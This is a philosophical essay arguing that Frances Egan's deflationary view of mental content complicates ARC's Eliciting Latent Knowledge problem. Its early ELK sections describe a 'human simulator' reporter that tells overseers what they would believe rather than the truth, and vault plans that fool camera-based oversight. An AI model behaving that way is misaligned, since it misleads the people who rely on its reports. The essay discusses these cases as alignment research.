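# Egan's Deflationary View of Mental Content and What It Means to Report What a Model Knows

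## What it means to report what a model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. A model that has learned to predict the world well may pick up facts that nobody can see from its outputs. The problem is to train the model to answer questions about those facts honestly, even when nobody can check the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem in December 2021 and described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

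Such a mapping needs some account of what the model's internal states are about. Philosophers of mind have debated the same question for decades, mostly in relation to brains. One of them, Frances Egan, holds that the answer depends partly on the purposes of whoever is explaining the system. If she is right, what a model knows may also depend on the explainer's purposes, in which case it is unclear what ARC is asking for.

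### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The standard example, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is a vault that holds a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI includes a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. A planner uses the predictor to test many sequences. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted footage gets the highest rating from that model.

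Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. Suppose one of them lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture in front of the lens. The footage looks perfect, so the planner picks that sequence. The predictor got the footage right, and it could hardly have done so without taking the thief's actions into account somewhere in its computation. Intuitively, it "knows" what the thief did. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because that would put the owner in an arms race with their own security system.

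*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes questioning the predictor through a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot, so they can supply the right answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the cases get hard.

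To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the ones that feed into it. It has a variable for what is at each point in space. The owner thinks more coarsely, with one variable for the diamond's location and values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Training might produce a reporter that finds the diamond among the predictor's points and answers with the owner's value that covers that location. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the *direct translator*. Training might instead produce the *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would conclude from only the footage, the actions and the predicted footage.

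The two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, because the data consist of cases that people get right. They therefore have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. If the people labelling the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss, because it copies their mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a plan fools the people watching, which is the case the owner wanted a reporter for.

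This difficulty has since been proved formally. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in conditions outside it. They prove that a training strategy with no preference among equally capable agents may then produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say both fit those labels perfectly, but they give different answers on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. If the training labels contain learnable mistakes, every agent capable enough to behave optimally under any change of conditions ends up simulating the evaluator. Writers still usually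 introduce the problem with the two kinds of reporter, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying degrees of oversight.

If we cannot tell the two reporters apart by their behaviour, the natural next step is to look inside the predictor, which requires deciding what in there counts as knowledge. Friedl and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that the agent and the developers share a single set of variables. An honest answer about a variable is then the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. They admit that without this assumption it may be hard even to define the problem, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

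### However the predictor works

ARC wants a method that gets a model to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", not just one that works on existing predictors. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. ARC sets this worst-case requirement partly because it fears that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. The requirement also makes proposals quicker to test, because a hypothetical predictor on which a proposal fails is enough to refute it, and inventing one is much quicker than running an experiment.

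The research takes the form of a game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* describes how the predictor might work internally. The builder says what an honest reporter would do with such a predictor. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce just as easily. The builder may argue that the scenario is incoherent, or that training would produce the good reporter instead. If neither argument works, the strategy is rejected, even if the scenario is unlikely.

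In the opening round, the breaker used the human simulator to defeat training on easy questions. In another round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the data. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer is now penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons entirely in human concepts but checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter also fits the operator's labels, but it would still miss tampering that lies outside those concepts.

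To win a round, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew better. Judging the last condition requires some idea of what knowing is.

### What ARC means by "knowledge"

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition. They pose the problem of modifying a model so that it still runs about as fast and predicts about as well as the original, but never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" (their quotation marks) to be worse than another. In place of a definition, they list seven features that together strongly suggest the model knew better.

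Some of the seven concern the question. It has to be about something definite in the world, call it Z. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand, the rival answers must differ a great deal, and the model must have a full grasp of how people use the relevant words. The others concern the part that Z plays in the model's success:

- The best output depends on Z, so that the loss would have been very different had Z been different.
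- Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with Z, and this correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss.
- On the particular input, the model's outputs score better in the actual world, where the withheld answer is true, than they would if the answer it gave were true, and they do so because of that same feature.

In the vault example, the feature would be whatever changes inside the predictor when a plan includes a swap. If the feature's link to the swap were broken, the predicted footage would be less accurate.

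Christiano and colleagues do not intend these as necessary conditions. Until someone finds a formal definition, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They also restrict themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, meaning plain questions with unambiguous right answers. Suppose people blamed flu on miasma while the AI's model of flu involved viruses. In their view, how the AI should answer questions about miasma is a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

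Christiano later summarized the idea by saying that a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. He added that this criterion is not well defined, and that this is the main way in which ELK is not well defined.

ARC's subsequent work relies more on explanation. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the approach as pointing to structure inside a model by searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in its output. Christiano set out a version of this at length in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano 2022). Ramana Kumar complained in a comment that the approach seemed merely to define "the predictor knows P" to mean that a mechanistic explanation of the predictor's outputs starts from P in its world model, in which case no counterexample could count against it. Christiano disagreed and called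 "know" an "intuitive waypoint" that ARC could skip if the word caused trouble.

These remarks suggest defining knowledge in terms of explanation, so that a predictor knows that p when a state with the content p helps explain why its predictions succeed.

The definition goes a little beyond ARC's wording, because it refers to a state with a content, while the seven features refer to something that correlates with Z. Suppose some state in the predictor is active whenever the diamond is on its pedestal. In all the training footage, it is also active whenever a diamond-shaped object is on the pedestal, and whenever nobody has disturbed the pedestal since the last frame, so it correlates equally well with all three conditions. The owner asked about the diamond, though, and a reporter that answers "yes" based on this state in effect assigns it one of three possible contents.

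Christiano and colleagues say the direct translator should apply the right functions from the predictor's variables to the owner's, but they concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what those functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the owner's net each have some "real" correspondence to the world, and that translation goes from the predictor's net to the world and from there to the owner's net.

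### The challenge from Egan

The vault example conflates what philosophers call the *vehicle* and the *content* of a representation. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that has causes and effects. The content is what is represented, and so the condition under which the representation is accurate. Maps are among Egan's (2018) central examples. The vehicle of a street map is paper and ink. Its content, which unlike the vehicle can be mistaken, might include that the station lies north of the river.

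In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan combines realism about vehicles with a pragmatic view of content. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan writes that a computational theory explains a capacity by the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and their regular links to the environment. Egan calls talk of what a state is about a *gloss*, an informal description that theorists add partly to suit their own purposes.

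Set beside the explanation-based definition, this gives an argument:

1. A predictor knows that p only if a state with the content p figures in the explanation of why its predictions succeed.
2. The full explanation of why its predictions succeed cites no cognitive content, meaning content about things in the world such as diamonds.
3. Cognitive content comes in with a gloss, and the explainer's interests partly decide which gloss.
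4. So there is no settled answer to what the predictor knows until someone supplies the interests.

The argument depends heavily on what "figures" means. If a content has to do explanatory work before the predictor can know it, steps 1 and 2 already imply that no predictor knows anything about diamonds, and step 3 is redundant. On a looser reading, a state with the content p can figure in an explanation because its vehicle does. Similarly, a folded map of Vienna under a table leg explains why the table has stopped wobbling, although its being a map of Vienna does not. Step 4 needs this looser reading, which allows the predictor to know things about diamonds but makes which things it knows depend on the gloss.

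Everything after step 1 comes from Egan, and her view depends on step 2 in particular. Shagrir explains why in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. If content about the world were a gloss and also helped determine which computation a system performs, then the computation would be partly a gloss, which Egan denies.

Step 3 is easy to overstate. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies take Egan to mean that the gloss is useful for our projects but doesn't describe anything real. The challenge requires only the weaker claim that the same mechanism has more than one acceptable gloss, and that only the explainer's purposes give a reason to choose between them.

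A reader of Egan's precis objected that theorists also need some interest to decide which correlations matter, so the theory itself should count as pragmatic, as the gloss does. Egan accepts that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic and that theorists start from a capacity they describe in terms of content, but she replies that the explanation they end up with need not be in those terms. If the objection is sound, it does not help ARC, because interests then enter into the explanation of the predictor's success as well as the description of what the predictor knows.

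Egan developed her account for theories of the brain, but she extends it to common-sense psychology, so it may also apply to everyday talk about knowledge. According to the BSPS (British Society for the Philosophy of Science) review of her book, she treats ascriptions of belief as mainly a useful gloss, much like ordinary measurement. The review's example is an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on the context.

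Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the plainest statement of the view that the challenge denies. His aim is a running log of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. He holds that these attitudes should follow from a complete theory of what gives mental states their content, together with the facts about the algorithm and the relevant facts about the environment, without reference to anyone's interests. Chalmers admits that no such theory exists and that one may not be possible. Existing theories base content on what a state carries information about, on how the system uses it, or, increasingly, on both. Chalmers grants that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. Egan thinks that calling a state a representation presupposes no special relation between the state and what it is about, so she would not expect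 the search for a complete theory to succeed. If it did succeed, and the theory gave each state a single content, step 3 would be false and the challenge would fail.

Nobody appears to have applied this argument to ARC's problem before; the version above is assembled from the two literatures. The essay *What Is a Mental State?* discusses Egan's deflationism as part of an account of minds that includes frontier AI. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) is closer to this argument. It argues that language models can have *tacit knowledge* in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that guides behaviour and that the rule correctly describes, even though the system contains no explicit statement of the rule. Behaviour that merely conforms to the rule is not enough. A classifier that tells cats from dogs may conform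 to both "pointy ears, so cat" and "slitted pupils, so cat", even though neither rule explains how it tells them apart.

This is close to ARC's thought that knowledge is whatever explains success. Budding adds in a footnote that a structure's semantic description, if it can have one, depends in some way on an outside observer who wants to explain the system's behaviour. That may be harmless when describing a model that already exists. But ELK requires a training method that yields correct reports from every possible predictor, and if correctness depends on a purpose, somebody has to state the purpose before training begins. The vault's owner wants to keep the diamond, but it is much less clear that this purpose determines a single correct translation for every predictor the breaker can invent.

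## The adding machine and the edge detector, explained without content

The argument against ARC depends on Egan's claim that a full explanation of a mechanism's success can leave out what its states are about in the world. She argues for it using two examples, an adding machine and a part of the visual system that detects edges.

### The adder

A mechanical adder might have two input wheels and an output wheel, each with ten resting positions 36 degrees apart. Someone turns one input wheel to about 72 degrees and the other to about 108, then pulls a lever, and the gears turn the output wheel to about 180. Egan uses two mappings to get from these angles to "2 + 3 = 5".

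The *realization function* groups physical states into vehicles. A wheel might stop at 71.6 degrees one day and 72.3 the next, but the gears work the same way at both angles, so both count as one state, "two places round". The temperature of the brass also doesn't affect how the gears work, so the function ignores it. The *interpretation function* then assigns each vehicle a number.

| | First input | Second input | Output |
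|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Vehicle | two places round | three places round | five places round |
| Physical state | 71.6° | 108.9° | 180.3° |

The bottom two rows describe a single causal process at two levels of detail, and the top row is a sum. The machine adds if the rows correspond for every pair of inputs, meaning that whenever the input wheels are in the states for n and m, the gears put the output wheel in the state for n + m. This machine fails for sums above nine because it has no positions for them. Every physical adder fails for some inputs, since there are infinitely many numbers. Egan accepts this, and adds that describing a brain as computing takes no more idealization than describing any other physical system that way. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff has argued that computational models cannot be literally true of physical systems, but Egan denies this in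 *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*.

A suitable mapping to numbers isn't enough to make something an adder. If you painted numbers beside the cracks in a wall so that every third number was the sum of the two before it, you, not the wall, would have done the adding. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, excludes such cases for this reason.

The numbers are the machine's mathematical content. This account of how the machine works doesn't depend on what anyone is counting, so it would be the same for a shepherd counting sheep or a shopkeeper counting coins.

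### The edge detector

We can easily explain an adder without mentioning the things it is used to count, such as sheep. Vision is a harder case, because seeing is normally seeing something. Egan's example comes from David Marr's theory of early vision, which includes a filter that takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and helps later stages find sharp changes. Egan (2013) points out in *How to think about mental content* that Marr thought the important description of this filter was the mathematical one, that it computes the *Laplacian of a Gaussian*.

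Suppose six points in a row have intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. The Laplacian is a kind of second derivative. For separate points in a row, it is the second difference, which is the step up to the next value minus the step up from the previous one. At the third point, the next step is 40 and the previous one is 0, which gives 40. At the fourth point, the next step is 0 and the previous one is 40, which gives −40. At the second and fifth points, both steps are 0. The filter's output for the second through fifth points is therefore 0, 40, −40, 0. The change of sign, called a *zero-crossing*, occurs exactly where the dark region meets the light one.

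The Gaussian part deals with noise. Suppose the values in an evenly grey stretch of the image alternate between 10 and 12. The second differences are 4, −4, 4, −4, so a detector that went by sign changes would find edges everywhere. To prevent this, the image is first smoothed by replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. Even the crude weights ¼, ½, ¼ turn every value in the stretch into 11, and the false edges disappear. The same weights turn the original row, with the 10s and 50s continuing beyond its ends, into 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. The change is now more gradual, but the second differences are 10, 10, −10, −10, so the sign still flips between the third and fourth points.

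A mechanism can do both steps in a single sum. Smoothing with these weights and then taking second differences gives the same result as adding a quarter of each value two places to the left and right, then subtracting half the value at the point itself. A real image has two dimensions, so the Laplacian adds the second derivatives along both.

The six numbers could also be sound pressures at six successive moments. The arithmetic would be the same, and the zero-crossing would mark the moment when the pressure jumped. Egan says that Marr's filter would compute the same function in an auditory system as in a visual one, and she thinks it quite possible that every sense has a mechanism of this kind. Her other regular example, Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, is just as general. On this theory, the brain finds the movement it needs by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. A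 sailor who knows the distance and bearing from the home port to the ship and to some buried treasure can set a course by the same subtraction.

Because the filter is so general, we need facts about an animal's surroundings to explain why it helps the animal see. In our surroundings, neighbouring points in an image usually receive similar amounts of light. Where the light changes sharply at the same place under several degrees of smoothing, there is usually a physical reason, such as the border of an object. If brightness varied at random across every surface, the filter would still produce zero-crossings, but they wouldn't help the animal avoid obstacles.

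### Moving the mechanism

Egan's 1999 paper makes the same point by imagining a transplant. Part of the visual system, the "visex", computes depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. The auditory system of some other creature contains a physically identical part, the "audex", which computes some property of sounds. If the two parts were swapped, neither creature would behave differently, and nothing different would go on in its head. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational mechanism, and that the organism around them is "just so much environment".

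Egan adapted the example from Martin Davies, who had used it to argue for the opposite view, that a mechanism's surroundings help determine what it computes. So the thought experiment does not settle much by itself. Egan's account implies that the states in a visual system are not essentially visual, which two other critics considered close to a refutation. She accepts this implication, and says that a visual state is just a state that has visual content under the interpretation appropriate to its actual environment. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, thinks this begs the question. Hearing may also use the Laplacian of a Gaussian, but whether its states are the same kind as those in vision might depend on what they represent. Egan classes them together for the sake of generality, because a theory's generalizations cover more cases when its categories depend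 on fewer facts about the surroundings. That is a good reason to have such a theory, but it doesn't show that there is nothing more to know about the visex.

In her 2013 paper, Egan imagines Visua, a mechanism on Earth that computes depth and has some states that correlate with the edges of objects. An exact duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, has the same states, but there they correlate with shadows. The duplicate is also part of a visual system, because tracking shadows helps creatures on Twin Earth find out what is around them. A publisher then asks for a single textbook to sell on both planets. "Edge" would be wrong on Twin Earth and "shadow" would be wrong on Earth, so the textbook's author settles on a new word, "edgedow", that covers both.

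The textbook sells badly. Readers dislike the vocabulary, and each planet needs its own appendix to explain how edgedows relate to the way the creatures there manage to see, which is what its readers wanted to know. Egan insists that "edgedow" is no less scientific than "edge", only less helpful to people who live among edges.

Correlations in the home environment don't settle what each mechanism represents. An opponent could reply that they do, and that the content is edges here and shadows there, with no need to consult readers. But Visua's states also correlate with edgedows at home, since every edge is an edgedow, so the correlation is compatible with either content.

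### What belongs to the theory and what belongs to the gloss

For the edge detector, the theory proper would contain the following, to apply a list from Egan's 2018 slides:

- the mathematical function, here the Laplacian of a Gaussian;
- the algorithm for computing it, such as the single weighted sum;
- the structures that the algorithm maintains, such as an array of intensity values;
- the processes that turn one structure into the next;
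- the ecological component, which consists of general facts about the normal environment, such as that sharp changes at several scales usually coincide at a physical boundary.

The gloss is the further statement that some state represents an edge. Egan holds that the theory proper is enough to explain why the animal usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails. In poor light, a shadow on the floor may produce the same zero-crossings as the border of a table. The filter does its usual arithmetic, but no object is there, and the animal walks around a shadow. We can say that the animal's state misrepresented the shadow as an edge. This compares the state with the task of finding objects, but it doesn't identify any further cause of the mistake.

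The ecological component mentions edges, so it is easy to confuse with the gloss. It states which external conditions correlate with an internal state, usually several, and the gloss picks one of them as what the state is about. The distinction matters for Egan's dispute with Mace and Roskies, who argue that neuroscientists can identify vehicles only by first assigning them contents. Experimenters do look for neural activity that correlates with some variable, such as a feature of a stimulus. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, on Brains Blog, Egan calls such variables "objective determinants of content, not content itself", and places their relation to the vehicle inside the theory. She keeps the gloss outside because theorists want their theories to hold even where a particular gloss, such as "edge" on Twin Earth, would make no sense.

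Even if content explains nothing, Egan thinks it has several uses for scientists, though whether they see it as a gloss is disputed. A gloss connects the mathematics to the question that started the inquiry, which was about the world (how does the animal see where the table is?). It lets us sort an animal's responses into correct ones and mistakes, and it helps us keep track of what matters at each stage of a long causal process. When the theory is unfinished, a content can also stand in for the missing part, so a theorist can call a structure an EDGE, as Marr did, before anyone knows how it works. Egan finds glosses elsewhere in science too. Bohr described the atom as a planetary system, and Maxwell described Faraday's lines of force as fluid moving through tubes.

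In Egan's view, none of this makes representations fictional. The state we describe as representing an edge causes the animal to step aside, and a fictional object can't cause anything. She thinks fictionalism is the right attitude only early on, when theorists use content as a placeholder for structures they haven't found yet. She also rejects *interpretivism*, which she associates with Daniel Dennett. Roughly, interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways an interpreter can predict by ascribing that belief. She objects that vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. She doesn't say the same of their contents, so her view of content is not very far from Dennett's.

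Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, reduces her account to three claims, which she repeats in her precis. They are that calling a state a representation presupposes no special relation to what it is about, that people always have pragmatic reasons for attributing content, and that a state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state might therefore have had another content, or none.

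### Whether a trained network counts

Egan offers an account of theories in cognitive science, which explain capacities such as seeing and grasping. She declines to say what makes something a representation in general. Philosophers have argued at length about whether the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate a steam engine, represents the engine's speed. Egan says her view has no implications for the governor. We might worry that it also has no implications for the predictor in the vault.

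There are good reasons to think Egan's account applies to a neural network that predicts the next frame of a video. Egan allows the vehicles in a neural network to be patterns of activation across its hidden units, as long as they help cause the behaviour that the theory explains and someone assigns them contents. Egan also says that this kind of mathematical description applies to both artificial and biological computers. Predicting the next frame is a capacity with a clear standard of success, so a theory has something to explain.

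Completing the theory is harder, because it requires an account of structures and processes, which a file of weights doesn't yet provide. Egan makes a similar complaint about Bayesian models of perception, which describe the brain as following the rules of probability but usually don't specify the internal states that carry out the calculation. Until they do, she says, accepting these models doesn't commit anyone to representations at all. The predictor certainly has internal states that play a causal role, but someone would have to find out how to group them.

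The ecological component is also less straightforward than it is for an animal. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, finds it hard to see what this component could be for an image classifier, which has access to the world only through its input data. But in ARC's case the data came from cameras recording the vault, where certain patterns of pixels went with the presence of a diamond, and this is the sort of fact Egan has in mind. The training set also gives a fairly precise meaning to "normal environment", but the plans that interest ARC take the vault outside that environment, which is a problem for applying Egan's account.

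### One device, AND and OR

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about which function a mechanism computes, and that this fact doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Consider a device whose wires carry three levels of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
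|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0 | 0 |
| low | high | medium | 0 | 1 |
| high | low | medium | 0 | 1 |
| high | high | high | 1 | 1 |

If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the device computes AND when medium counts as 0, and OR when medium counts as 1. Testing it with medium voltages doesn't help us decide between the two groupings, because both fit all nine combinations of inputs. For example, low and medium inputs give a medium output, which means "0 AND 0 is 0" under the first grouping and "0 OR 1 is 1" under the second.

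Shagrir (2020) bases the "master argument" of *In defense of the semantic view of computation* on systems of this sort. Some physical systems implement different automata at the same time and place, even in the same physical properties. Shagrir concludes that we need semantic properties, meaning facts about what the states represent, to say which computation such a system performs.

Shagrir's commentary on Egan's book, part of Brains Blog's *Symposium*, uses a simpler gate with only two voltages. Its output is high if at least one input is high. If high means 1, this is an OR gate. If low means 1, it is an AND gate, because the output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir then connects the gate to a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grip. In one version, high voltage signals pressure, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In the other, low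 voltage signals pressure, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. Although the gate is the same in both versions, we would explain the first arm by saying that the gate computes OR and the second by saying that it computes AND.

Something outside the gate must therefore determine whether it computes AND or OR, and Shagrir proposes that it is what the voltages represent about pressure on the arm. This would bring cognitive content into the theory proper. Shagrir argues that Egan cannot avoid this by refusing to distinguish AND from OR, because mathematical content would then be a gloss as well.

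In Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the outside facts are causal facts about which voltages reach the gate and how it responds to them. She says that specifying the gate's behaviour under each input fully determines its computational description, without our having to ask what represents what.

This seems right as a reply to Shagrir's case for content, since anyone with the wiring diagram can explain both arms. But Egan grants that we can interpret the gate as OR under some input voltages and AND under others, so the function we ascribe to it depends on what it is connected to. That fits poorly with the visex, which was supposed to compute the same function wherever anyone put it. A transplanted device certainly keeps its pattern of input and output voltages, but the name we give its function may change.

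The three-level device raises a further difficulty, because both functions can matter at once. Suppose its output wire runs to an alarm that sounds only at high voltage and to a lamp that lights at medium or above. If the inputs are always high or low, the alarm sounds when both are high, and the lamp lights when at least one is. We would call the device an AND gate to explain the alarm and an OR gate to explain the lamp. Egan could put the full three-level table into the theory proper and treat AND and OR as two summaries of it. That would keep cognitive content out of the theory proper, but our choice of summary would then depend on whether we wanted to explain the alarm or the lamp.

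### Presidents, grams and vectors

Facchin has stranger reinterpretations. We can also interpret an adder whose inputs run from 1 to 9 as computing a function on US presidents that maps Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln, because they were the seventh, ninth and sixteenth presidents. Even when we know which function a gate computes, we may not know what its states represent. A NOT gate computes negation whichever of its two states we call "true". Looking at the larger machine doesn't help, because we can swap "true" and "false" throughout and still describe it as computing something. Egan can't dismiss this as a problem about the gloss, because she puts mathematical content in the theory.

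According to Shagrir, Egan sets such cases aside in her book because they explain nothing. Mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organization behind a capacity, and presidents don't help describe it. Egan also compares mathematical content to measurement. As Orlandi explains it, an object with a mass of seven grams has no meaningful relation to the number seven. We use the number because the relations among numbers match the relations among masses. On this view, presidents would be an unusual scale for the adder, and the gears would turn the same way whichever scale we used. Orlandi wonders whether anything this thin should be called content, and adds that a realist will want to know why the mapping works so well.

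Egan has described the status of mathematical content in different ways. In 2013 she wrote that even this kind of content "has a pragmatic rationale", since theorists like to describe mechanisms using a toolbox of functions they already understand. In her 2018 slides, she recommends being straightforwardly realist about mathematical contents. In the precis of her book, she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector. The computational description is justified if it captures the causal organization, and talk of representing vectors is part of that description.

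I think the presidents are harmless in the way Fahrenheit is. The comparison with measurement helps less with the alarm and the lamp, where the two descriptions group the voltages differently instead of renaming them, so the choice of what to explain matters. The argument against ARC can still survive this. It requires an explanation of the predictor's success that doesn't mention diamonds, and a theorist's preference for describing the predictor in terms of vectors doesn't make diamonds a necessary part of that explanation.

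### Networks that make the same mistakes

Facchin also uses evidence from neural networks to argue that cognitive content is sometimes needed for an explanation. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier mislabels it with high confidence. An image that fools one classifier will often fool another in the same way, even if the second has a different number of layers and different weights. Facchin reasons that if mathematical contents explained the errors, networks that make the same errors should have similar mathematical contents. But networks with different weights have different mathematical contents.

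Facchin says that the explanations researchers do offer refer to things in the world. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine would give to altered images, and people guessed right well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that the networks fail to distinguish looking like a thing from appearing to really be that thing. A plush tiger, for example, looks like a tiger but doesn't appear to be a real one. Ilyas and colleagues traced the errors to image features that help predict labels but become unreliable when the image is slightly altered.

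This argument treats the weights as part of a network's mathematical content, but for Egan that content consists mainly of the arguments and values of the function a mechanism computes. Here those are images, represented as vectors, and probabilities for each label. Two networks with different weights can compute almost the same function, just as two adders with different gears can both add, which would explain why the networks make the same mistakes. The proposal from Ilyas and colleagues also looks much like an ecological component, since it describes which patterns in the images go with which labels. Facchin replies that the errors carry over even between networks with different training sets, but two large collections of ordinary photographs share many patterns.

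His argument is stronger when he points out that these explanations rely on a human standard of similarity. We call the classifier's answer an error because, to us, the altered picture is still a picture of the same thing. Egan can agree, because in her view one purpose of the gloss is to distinguish mistakes from correct answers.

### What the weights settle

We start out knowing much more about an artificial network than a neuroscientist knows about a brain. The hardware's engineers fixed which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, so no one has to decide how to classify a medium voltage. Given the architecture and the weights, we can calculate the network's output for any input, including inputs it never received in training. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation*, counts this as a strength of mathematical descriptions, which let theorists predict what a device will do far beyond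 the cases they have observed.

But a formula with billions of weights doesn't give us the understanding that Egan expects from a familiar function such as vector subtraction. To find a familiar function inside the network, we have to group its activations, which brings back the problem of the alarm and the lamp. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.9 when two conditions both hold, 0.5 when only one does, and 0.1 when neither does. One later unit responds only to activations above 0.7, so it responds when both conditions hold. Another responds to any activation above 0.3, so it responds when at least one holds. The weights determine all these responses, but they don't determine whether the hidden unit computes AND or OR, because its output serves as AND for the first later unit and as OR for the second.

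This may not matter much for ARC's purposes, because the explanation-based definition already specifies that the success of the predictor's predictions is what needs explaining. If only the unit with the 0.7 threshold affected the predicted footage, the explanation would use the AND grouping. If both units affected it, the explanation would need both groupings.

We can learn less about the outside world from the weights. A small network that had learned the edge filter from the six-point example would have the weights ¼, 0, −½, 0, ¼, and it could have learned them from photographs or from sound recordings. We would have to look at the photographs and the tables to find out that its zero-crossings correlate with the borders of tables. We would then find that they also correlate with sharp changes in brightness and with edgedows.

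## The frog and the fly, and how interests choose a content

When a fly passes in front of a frog, a cell in the frog's eye fires and its tongue shoots out. Philosophers have argued for decades about what this firing means, usually using a simplified version of the physiology. In the version in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the frog has an array of such cells, and each one sends the tongue to a different place. The cells inhibit one another, so only one triggers a strike at a time. Let R be the firing of one of these cells. In the frog's pond, R nearly always happens because a fly is in the right place, but it would also happen if someone dangled a dark pellet there on a fine wire.

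The usual candidates for the content of R are *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing*. A fly is all three, so R correlates with all three, much as a zero-crossing correlates with both edges and edgedows. The pellet fits only the last, because it is neither a fly nor food. A frog that strikes at the pellet has made a mistake if R means *fly*, but if R means *small dark moving thing*, the frog was right about what was there, even though it got no food.

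### Causes, functions and maps

Egan holds that a theory of content should give each state a definite content and allow for mistakes. The second requirement depends on the first, since a state can't be mistaken unless something settles what would make it accurate. Most philosophers who build such theories also want them to be *naturalistic*, which means they explain what gives a state its content without appealing to meaning or to what anyone wants to explain. Otherwise the theory would assume part of what it was supposed to account for.

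On a causal theory, very roughly, R means *fly* if flies cause it. But a fly causes R through a pattern of light on the retina, so the pattern causes R too. Pellets also cause it, and unless the theory excludes them, R will mean *fly or pellet* and the frog will never be wrong. Fred Dretske suggested counting only the causes at work during a learning period. That excludes pellets if the young frog meets only flies, but every fly it meets is also a small dark moving thing. Jerry Fodor suggested that pellets don't count because they cause R only because flies do, whereas flies would cause it even if pellets didn't. For the frog, this seems to favour *small dark moving thing*, since R responds to flies only because it responds to things that look like that. Egan adds that Fodor's final version needs three rather unintuitive conditions and still doesn't produce fully definite contents.

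Teleological theories appeal to natural functions instead. On these theories, R means whatever it has the function of indicating, just as the heart has the function of pumping blood. Ruth Millikan developed the first such theory in 1984, but supporters of the approach have never agreed on what the frog represents. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, attributes the answer *fly* to Sterelny, *frog food* to Millikan and *small dark moving thing* to Neander. Even those who choose *fly* have to rule out *undetached fly part*, a problem that goes back to W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a fly, there is also an undetached part of a fly, and a frog that swallows one swallows the other, so a detector of undetached fly parts would have fed the frog's ancestors just as well.

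Other philosophers compare mental representations to maps, which represent places by having a similar structure. The frog's cells correspond one by one to places in front of it, so the array is a little like a map, but it could equally well be a map of flies, of small dark moving things, or of spots on the retina. Similarity also can't be enough for representation, because a city is similar to its street map but doesn't represent it. These philosophers therefore have to explain how the frog uses the array, which brings back the question of whether it is finding flies, food or small dark things.

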